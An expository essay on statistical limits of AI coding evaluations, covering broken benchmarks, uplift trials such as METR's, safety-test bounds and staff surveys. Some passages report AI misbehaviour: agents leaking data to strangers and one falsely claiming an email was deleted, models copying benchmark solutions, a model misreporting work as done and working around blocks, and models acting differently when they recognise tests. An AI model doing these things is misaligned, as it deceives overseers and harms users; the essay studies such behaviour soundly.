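METR assumed in its comparison that the benchmark's tests rarely reject good work. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's engineers examined the tests directly and found far more faults.

The original SWE-bench contained tasks that no agent could pass by following the instructions. In 2024, Cognition noticed one whose test required the exact wording of an error message that appeared nowhere in the issue. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and released 500 of them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The new version became the standard measure of progress in AI coding.

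In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. Many of the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One imported a function named get_annotation, so a correct solution failed if it used any other name. Other tests checked for work that the task hadn't described. In one case, the task described a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

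The flawed problems amount to about 82 of the 500. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 84%. This count does not necessarily contradict METR's finding of one valid patch among 27 issues, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have flaws, and a patch that fails a flawed test can also be wrong.

The other reason was that answers had leaked. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark's problems, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from little more than the task's ID. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. Because flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, nobody can tell how far a given score is off, or in which direction.

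OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An agent that solved every sound task and no broken one would score only about 70%, so the best model must have passed many of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests that incomplete fixes could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied the solution from the project's history, which is why the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June.

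OpenAI named no successor, and several benchmarks are now used instead. Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra features Terminal-Bench 4.0. Vrdoljak and colleagues keep 76 of their 100 tasks private to limit leakage.

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark responds most directly to METR's finding. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its tasks and defined what they would merge (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch that misses any of a task's mandatory requirements scores zero. These standards can be stricter than a team's own. On one task, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed because it sent only the first line of a long warning through a new logging function and printed the rest directly, although users would see the same text either way. A team that doesn't mind such things could find that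 an agent does better on the team's work than the benchmark suggests.

The new scores also depend heavily on the version of the benchmark. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. SWE-2's scores include partial credit. If they were success rates, a trial with six to nine successes in twenty would be compatible with both. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reports a separate pass rate, which is better to compare with a trial that grades success or failure.

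Vendors also publish scores on benchmarks that nobody outside the company can inspect. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every score should come with a record of how people audited the benchmark, what they removed and how they checked for leaks. A team that can't find such a record has more reason to run its own trial, but a trial result that matches the published score is less reassuring.

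### When a small trial settles the question

A small trial shows that a benchmark score doesn't predict an agent's success rate on a team's own work if the team drew the tasks at random, defined success in advance and got a number of successes outside the range compatible with the score. For a score of 70%, eight successes in twenty tasks would be enough. The team can then expect a success rate below 70% on its own tasks, whatever the reason for the shortfall.

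To find the reason for a gap, the team has to grade each attempt twice, once with the tests and once on whether they would use the work. Suppose fourteen of the twenty attempts pass the tests, but the team would use only seven of them. The agent did as well on the tests as its benchmark score suggested, so the team's stricter standard is the likely cause of the gap. The usable share of test-passing work is 7 of 14, with an exact interval from 23% to 77%. METR's larger study also applied two standards to the same patches.

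Twenty tasks are too few to confirm a score to within 10 points, but they can be enough to show that an agent completes more than half of such tasks, which may be all the team needs to know. If the agent succeeds on 15 of the 20, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 51% to 91%.

A count inside the compatible range leaves the question open. If the score is very low and the worry is that the true rate is even lower, any count leaves it open. A match can also come from differences that cancel out. If the team's tasks are easier than the benchmark's, the agent might pass the tests on 90% of them, and if the team accepts 78% of that work, the success rate is about 70%. A benchmark score of 70% would then look accurate until the team's tasks or standards changed.

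A benchmark and a field trial sometimes measure different things. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This is consistent with the index, because a model can be the best available and still fall short of what an employer requires.

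## Measuring what an agent adds to a person's work

Uplift is the change in a person's speed or success caused by access to an AI system. Measuring it requires comparing how the work went with the agent to how the same work would have gone without it. A count of the agent's successes describes only the work done with the agent, so it cannot show whether anyone gains by using it.

Suppose an agent completes 12 of 20 tasks that would each take a developer 30 minutes alone, and the developer redoes the eight failures by hand. If writing the request and checking the result takes 10 minutes per task, the whole job takes 20 × 10 + 8 × 30 = 440 minutes, compared with 600 without the agent. If it takes 20 minutes per task, the job takes 640 minutes, 40 more than without the agent, even though the agent still completes 12 of the 20 tasks.

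Husain and colleagues had times with and without Devin for only one task, a conflict check that a team member wrote by hand after spending hours on it with Devin. Those hours had probably taught the team member something about the problem, which would bias the comparison slightly against Devin. A person can't do the same task twice from a fresh start, so a trial that measures what an agent adds has to compare different people or different tasks.

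### Three ways to make the comparison

One way is to randomise people, giving the agent to half of the participants, and everyone can do the same tasks. This design can capture effects that carry over from one task to the next, such as learning to use the agent. But people differ widely in speed, and tasks done by the same person are correlated, just as tasks from the same repository are. If 16 people do 15 tasks each and the correlation within a person is 0.1, the 240 tasks count as only 100 independent ones.

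A trial can also randomise tasks within each person. Each participant lists upcoming tasks, and a coin flip for each task decides whether AI is allowed. Fast and slow workers then appear in both conditions, so differences between people mostly cancel out. But participants have to accept the result of every flip, including those that take the agent away.

A team choosing between two agents can run both on the same tasks, because an agent, unlike a person, can start afresh. This paired comparison shows which agent succeeds more often, but it does not measure uplift, because neither run shows what a person would have done alone.

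### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose one agent has a true success rate of 40% and another has 60%, and each attempts its own twenty tasks. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.6 × 0.4/20) = 0.155

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 30 percentage points in this trial. The true difference is only 20 points, so the trial will detect it only if chance raises the observed difference by more than 10 points. The trial's power is 25% by the normal approximation and only 14% with Fisher's exact test, which is safer with so few tasks.

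For 80% power, the number of tasks per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.20² ≈ 95

That makes 190 tasks in all. If the true difference were 10 points, the team would need about four times as many.

A paired comparison can need far fewer tasks. Tasks on which both agents succeed or both fail don't show which is better, so the standard exact test (McNemar's) uses only those on which one succeeds and the other fails. If the agents are equally good, each such task is like a coin flip. If one agent wins all five such tasks, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, and if it wins all six, the p-value is 0.031. Significance at the 0.05 level therefore requires at least six such tasks, or at least nine if the other agent wins one of them.

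How much pairing helps depends on how closely the two agents' results are related. The table again uses true rates of 40% and 60%.

| Relation between the agents' results | Only the weaker agent succeeds | Only the better agent succeeds | Power with 20 tasks | Tasks for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 16% of tasks | 36% of tasks | 15% | about 100 |
| Closely related | 5% | 25% | 20% | about 60 |
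| Weaker agent never wins alone | 0% | 20% | 20% | about 40 |

In the last row, running forty tasks twice provides as much information as running 190 separate tasks. With twenty tasks, even the best paired design fails to detect a 20-point difference four times out of five. Twenty tasks give 98% power to detect a 50-point difference if the better agent succeeds where the weaker one fails on half of the tasks and the reverse never happens.

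### Why significant results from small trials are too large

Low power also inflates the significant differences that a trial finds. In the example with 25% power, the true difference is 20 points, but only an observed difference above 30 points counts as significant. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the true difference by at least half. On average, significant results show a difference of about 40 points, twice the true one.

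Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this factor the exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error. They also define the type S (sign) error, the probability that a significant result has the wrong sign, which is only about 0.2% in this example. But if the true rates are 48% and 52%, the trial's power is about 6%, its significant results overstate the difference by a factor of about nine on average, and 23% of them favour the worse agent.

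Trials with this little power are common in other fields. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) finds a median power of 13% among the randomised trials it examines, and gives an exaggeration ratio of 2.9 for a trial with that power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds that when language models are compared on shared test items, the exaggeration is larger for smaller test sets and for pairs of models that agree on fewer items.

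Part of the ratio comes from ignoring the sign of each estimate, not from selecting significant results. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* points out that with 10% power the ratio is about 3.5, but it would be 1.4 even without any selection. At 25% power, the ratio without selection would be 1.07, so ignoring the sign matters little.

The remedy is to decide before the trial to report the difference and its interval, whatever they are. Gelman and Carlin also recommend calculating the likely exaggeration from a plausible effect size. That effect size should come from outside evidence, because the trial's own estimate is the number in doubt.

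*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets 33 guidelines for trials of people using AI and recommends a stricter significance level, 0.005, for new causal claims. In the example, that would raise the number of tasks needed per group from 95 to about 160. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by contrast, argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking statistical power. Closely observing a few people can show how an agent helps or gets in the way. But a claim about the size of the effect, such as "this tool makes our developers a fifth faster", can't be supported by description without a comparison.

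### METR's trial with sixteen developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of this kind, run by METR. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

Each developer listed real bug reports, features and other work, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Defining the tasks before the flip mattered because AI can inflate measures of output such as lines of code or the number of pull requests without anyone getting more done. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they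 usually recorded their screens.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The estimate comes from the regression

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The change in time is e^β − 1. Including the forecast removes much of the variation that comes from some tasks being longer than others. It also corrects for bad luck in the coin flips, which had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group (116 minutes by forecast, compared with 106). A simple ratio of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

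The slowdown held up in several checks. It was 25% when measured from the screen recordings, and between 14% and 23% under extreme assumptions about tasks that had not yet been through review. Becker and colleagues found AI in use on only 3 of 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to prompt the AI, wait for it and review its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

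The size of the effect is still quite uncertain despite these checks. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.079 on the log scale and a p-value of about 0.03, which is above the proposed threshold of 0.005. If the true slowdown for these developers had been 10%, the trial would have had about a 23% chance of producing a statistically significant result, and the significant results from repeated trials would have averaged a slowdown of about 22%. METR's estimate of 19% is therefore quite compatible with a true effect half as large.

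A small trial can reliably detect only a large saving in time. If the tasks varied as much as METR's, and half were done with AI and half without, a trial would need about 240 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% cut in time, but only about 25 to have the same chance of detecting a 50% cut. With 20 tasks, the agent would have to cut the time by about 54% for the trial to have that chance. These estimates use the normal approximation.

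### Who the sixteen developers represent

METR got usable evidence from sixteen people because each supplied about fifteen tasks and worked under both conditions. But the interval mainly describes these developers on tasks like theirs, because METR did not draw them at random from a larger group. It recruited through professional networks, online communities and GitHub profiles, received 51 expressions of interest, and narrowed these to about 20 people, some of whom dropped out.

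Becker and colleagues calculated the main interval without grouping tasks by developer because they had randomised tasks and had not sampled developers at random. Grouping by developer gave similar intervals, while resampling both developers and tasks gave a somewhat wider one. When the effect was estimated separately for each developer, 12 of the 16 were slower with AI. If AI were equally likely to slow or speed up any given developer, at least 12 would fall on the same side about 8% of the time.

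The developers were also an unusual group, having worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The study found moderate evidence that AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues state that the results do not show that AI fails to help most developers, and are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

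In a trial with sixteen people, a subgroup can contain only one person. The trial found a speed-up of roughly 25% for developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, but only one developer was in that group. After publication, a second developer reported having had over 100 hours. Adding that developer's tasks moved the estimate to about zero.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an outside reanalysis, estimates how far the result applies to other settings. It assumes that the effect of AI differs between settings about as much as effects do in collections of medical and economic trials. The estimate for METR's own developers hardly changed, but the probability that AI slows people down on average across settings was only 66–79%. Under one version of the model, a new study could find anything from a 2.4-fold speed-up to a 2.8-fold slowdown. These ranges depend almost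 entirely on the assumed variation, because a single study can't show how much effects differ between studies. Assuming some variation is still more realistic than the usual assumption that the effect is the same everywhere.

### How fast people felt

The developers judged AI's effect on their speed less accurately than they judged how long tasks would take. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%. Specialists in economics and machine learning, who forecast the result from a description of the study, expected cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

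The developers' forecast times still correlated with actual times at about 0.6, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. They were better at judging which tasks suited AI than at judging its overall effect. One possible reason they misjudged the overall effect is that working with AI felt easier, as some reported. After the study, 69% continued to use Cursor.

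In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but questions about the value of their work gave medians of only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but the dashboard is worth only as much as an hour of the researcher's usual work. The researcher built the dashboard ten times as fast but produced no more value than in a usual hour. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) therefore distinguishes between uplift (the gain from using AI) on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value.

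Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect the public work of two, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the medians may not represent technical workers in general. A team can use a survey to find out where its developers think AI helps, but not to measure how much time it saves.

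### The follow-up that developers' habits undermined

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and the same basic design. Although this trial was much larger than the first, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its data did not reliably measure the effect of AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
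|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Both of its intervals include zero, but some people took the −18% as proof of an 18% productivity gain. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects this misreading. The change between the trials is better supported than the speed-up. Treating the estimates for the original group and for the ten who returned as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between +19% and −18%. But the second estimate does not include six of the original developers, and the trials differed in more than their AI tools.

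The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. According to METR (2026), more developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks unaided. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours without AI and 10% less with it, and two tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. Using AI on all ten would cut the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving is 10%. Randomising the remaining eight can't correct this, because randomisation protects only against differences between tasks that enter the trial.

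The comparison had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Those who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and the withheld tasks are a good reason to think so, but how much larger can't be determined from the data.

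TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate the effect of the missing tasks and developers from the published data. The overall speed-up was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, and the largest estimate for any one developer was 25%. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled those with the largest gains, which gave a speed-up of about 20%.

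TFD stresses that this figure is a rough illustration, and it could be wrong in either direction. Half is probably too high for the share of tasks that are missing, because 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks. But cutting a task from 20 hours to two is a far larger gain than any TFD used to stand in for the missing tasks. TFD also gave no intervals, and it chose the one-hour cut-off partly because that made the difference between tasks larger.

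### Trials for people who already use AI

METR listed several ways to continue. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to follow the rules. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but would put off even more of the people who rely on AI and have less statistical power. Giving everyone a fixed task would prevent them from choosing their tasks. METR also plans to use questionnaires, records of how developers use AI, and tests of agents working alone.

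METR's pilot of November 2026 used one fixed task to compare two Claude models. Every participant had an AI model, so the estimated speed-up of 1.8 times measures how much faster people worked with the newer model than with the older one, not how much faster they worked than they would have without AI. With only one task, adding participants would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether it holds for other work.

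*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheap version with more tasks. Engineers would use each new model on about 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI, at a cost of around $10,000 per model, and the researchers would compare those times with estimates of how long the tasks take without AI. This avoids paying people to work for days by hand, but if the estimates are double the true times, the calculated speed-up would also be double the true one. Comparisons between models would suffer less, because the same error would affect each model.

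METR's difficulties are typical of the field. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about randomised trials of people using AI in areas such as education, labour and cybersecurity. The practitioners described models that change during a study, participants who come to use AI in their ordinary work, wide differences in skill with AI, and settings where it is hard to keep the two conditions separate. Paskov and colleagues document solutions such as shared libraries of standard tasks and evaluation systems that track versions, so that a later study can repeat an earlier one.

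A small team can guard against some of these problems as METR did in its first trial, by fixing the task list before assignment and checking whether people followed the rules. It should also count every task in the group it was assigned to, even if someone used AI on a task where it was forbidden. Otherwise people can undo the randomisation by moving the hardest tasks to the AI group. The team also needs a rule for unfinished tasks, such as recording the time spent up to a fixed limit.

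Studies that use company records don't have to take AI away from anyone, but they lack random assignment. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses the different dates on which 718 firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A trial that measures time only until the developer submits the code would miss this extra work, because it falls to somebody else.

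METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also relied on records, because nobody could observe the same company without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI.

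## What a few trials can say about safety

A team testing an agent for safety usually looks for a particular harm, such as a leaked password or a deleted database. One documented case proves that the agent can cause that harm, but a trial with no such case is much weaker evidence that it can't.

### Finding failures

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of live agents. The six named agents ran on isolated virtual machines and had email accounts, lasting memory and command-line access. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it by email or on the chat platform Discord.

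The agents often did what strangers told them. One sent a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner, and most of the emails had nothing to do with that researcher. Another refused to give out a social security number from an email, but revealed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. In a third case, a researcher emailed an agent a secret and then pressed it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email set-up and said it was done. Its owner then found the email still in the mailbox.

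The owner's check is what makes that case good evidence. A grader who relied on the agent's own report would have recorded a success.

Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which they resisted. They did not try to estimate a failure rate, and 11 of 16 isn't one, because they designed their attacks to succeed and then chose which cases to present. The failures also depend on the set-up, which used an early version of the agent software and put few limits on the agents' tools. A team with a better-protected agent can't conclude that its agent would also leak emails, but it can test the agent with the same attack.

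If nobody is attacking the agent and the tasks are drawn at random, a failure that occurs on each task with probability p will appear at least once in n tasks with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure rate | 20 tasks | 100 tasks | 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |

A small trial is therefore likely to find common failures but miss most rare ones, which may matter more in total. Suppose an agent has fifty different ways of failing, each of which occurs on 0.2% of tasks. Together they affect about 10% of tasks. A trial of twenty tasks will probably reveal at least one of them, but on average only two. Fixing those two would leave the agent almost as unreliable as before.

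In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a simple estimate that can be used to predict new kinds of failure. The chance that the next task produces one is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tasks. If twenty tasks produce three kinds of failure, once each, that chance is about 3/20, or 15%. If the same three kinds keep recurring and no others appear, most of the common failures have probably shown up.

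Testers can find more safety problems by choosing risky tasks. If an agent destroys data on 1% of all tasks but on 10% of file clean-up tasks, 20 clean-up tasks are as likely to reveal the problem as 210 random ones.

### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose that an agent does no harm in any of n runs. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p at which the chance of such a clean trial falls to 5%:

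(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For twenty clean runs, the bound is 13.9%. An agent that fails on one task in eight would still have about a 7% chance of a clean trial, so the team can't exclude it. (The two-sided exact interval for the same result reaches 17%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.)

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. By this rule, p is 15% for twenty clean runs and 1% for three hundred.

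| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

How low the bound needs to be depends on the harm and on how often the agent will run. If an agent handles 400 bug reports a year and has a 1% chance of doing serious damage on each, the team can expect about four such cases a year and has a 98% chance of at least one. A trial of twenty bug reports would probably include no such case.

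These figures hold only if the runs are independent and the grader catches every failure. If the twenty tasks come from five repositories and count as only about 10.5 independent ones, the bound rises from 14% to roughly 25%. If the grader catches half the failures, the team can rule out only failure rates above 28%. Unnoticed failures are a problem when the agent reports on its own work, as with the undeleted email.

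Records of ordinary use give some idea of how often agents fail in ways a small trial would miss. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic examined 886 day-to-day uses by its own staff. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. The rate of working around blocks was therefore about 1%, with a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 1.9%. Anthropic used Claude to find these problems, so the true numbers could be higher.

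### Very low failure rates

Some software, such as the flight controls of an airliner, must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Two papers from 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Littlewood and Strigini and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Butler and Finelli, concluded that testing can't establish failure rates this low.

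Littlewood and Strigini also made the point in Bayesian terms. If nobody knows anything about a program's failure rate beforehand, and it then runs for a thousand hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running another thousand without failing. Similarly, with a uniform prior on its failure rate, an agent that has completed twenty clean runs has a 21/41, or 51%, chance of completing twenty more.

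Butler and Finelli examined a possible solution, combining several programs so that one catches another's errors. If an agent does something harmful once in a hundred tasks, and a monitor misses one harmful action in a hundred, multiplying the two rates gives one unnoticed harm in ten thousand tasks. But the multiplication is valid only if the agent and monitor fail independently, and confirming that takes about as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly. An agent and a monitor based on the same model could easily share a blind spot.

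Showing that an agent is safe is even harder, for three reasons. The most obvious is that some people will try to make it fail. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts. Attackers also learn from their failures, like the researcher who requested the whole email. We learn almost nothing about this risk from clean runs on ordinary tasks.

A bound from 299 clean runs also applies only to the set-up and mix of tasks tested. It stops applying when the developer updates the model or users start to give the agent different work. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could even edit their own operating instructions, so an agent could change during a trial.

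Lastly, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If an agent recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those, a real failure rate of 10% will look like 5%. If it recognises every test, even many clean runs are no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 more often mentioned being tested than earlier models did, and reasoned more about how graders would see its work. Anthropic judged that this was unlikely to have undermined its safety conclusions, partly because some of the tests used real company code, which the model would find hard to tell from ordinary work. A small field trial has the same advantage because its tasks are real.

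Developers can also limit what the agent can do. Checking that an agent has no permission to delete a database takes minutes and may be better evidence of safety than a thousand runs without harm. But removing one tool doesn't always prevent the harm. The agent without a tool for deleting emails did more damage in another way.

### The staff surveys

Anthropic has had to rule out an ability that is hard to test. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for dangerous abilities, required extra safety measures once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. At first, Anthropic used automated research tasks as evidence that its models could not do this, because a model that failed the tasks could hardly do the whole job.

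By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of those tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, therefore based the conclusion "primarily" on a survey of 16 technical staff. They judged whether three months of improvements to the software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

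Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the survey result as 0 of 16.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this argument with access to the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. One of its main objections was that the lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

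Another reason for doubt was METR's own trial, in which developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The Opus 4.6 respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. METR also objected that ruling out full automation was not enough, because research could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people only set the direction.

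The follow-up also has a statistical problem, because when a team asks again only the people who gave a worrying answer, the count of worrying answers can fall but never rise. Some of the eleven may also have misunderstood the question, and nobody checked. METR rated this a minor issue and had no reason to think the conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, but it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) published two versions of the review and recommends the original, in which it objects to the statement that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. It dropped the objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

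Even so, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original evidence. Its review was not fully independent because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Anthropic removed nothing.

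### Why more respondents would not settle it

A confidence interval on the survey would estimate the share of Anthropic's staff who would give a particular answer, not the chance that Opus 4.6 could do the job. Treating 0 of 16 as a clean trial gives an upper bound of 17%, and the first answers, 5 of 16, have an exact interval of 11% to 59%. Even as estimates of staff opinion, these figures would be valid only if the 16 were a random sample, which they weren't.

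The 16 answers are not independent tests of the model, because the respondents work at the same company, use the same tools and have tried the same model for a similar time. If the model could do the job only with software that nobody there had built yet, all 16 respondents could be wrong for the same reason.

For example, suppose there is a 20% chance beforehand that a model can do the job. If it can't, everyone answers no. If it can, there is a 25% chance that the whole staff misses it for some shared reason, and otherwise at least one respondent notices. After a unanimous no, the chance that the model can do the job is

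(0.20 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80) = 5.9%

Surveying 1,600 staff instead of 16 would give a more precise estimate of what the staff believe, but it would not reduce the chance that they share a mistake. To reduce that chance, the company needs a different kind of evidence, such as a month-long trial in which the model attempts a researcher's whole job.

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was much stronger. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after follow-up conversations, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it held none this time. The raw answers for the two models barely differ, with 5 of 16 people outside the "unlikely" group for Opus 4.6 and about 5 of 18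 for Mythos Preview. A survey this small and coarse could not detect even a large jump in ability.

The survey also mattered less. Anthropic said it concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. By then the threshold had changed to a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic described the conclusion as a qualitative judgement by one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and watching how research was going.

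Months of daily use can reveal far more than a questionnaire. But outsiders can't check the judgement, and the examples Anthropic published to support it, such as a tutorial in which users kept finding errors, show only that the model sometimes fails, as researchers do. How often the model fails and whether anyone can prevent it matter more, so the later count of failures in 886 uses is an improvement.

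### What replaced the surveys

Anthropic again relied mainly on daily use to explain its conclusion about Mythos 5, this time without a staff survey. It supported that with the count of failures and a score that combines many benchmarks to track progress over time. In September, it gave the same two grounds for Mythos 5.1, no replacement of staff and no doubling in pace. It also described Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers.

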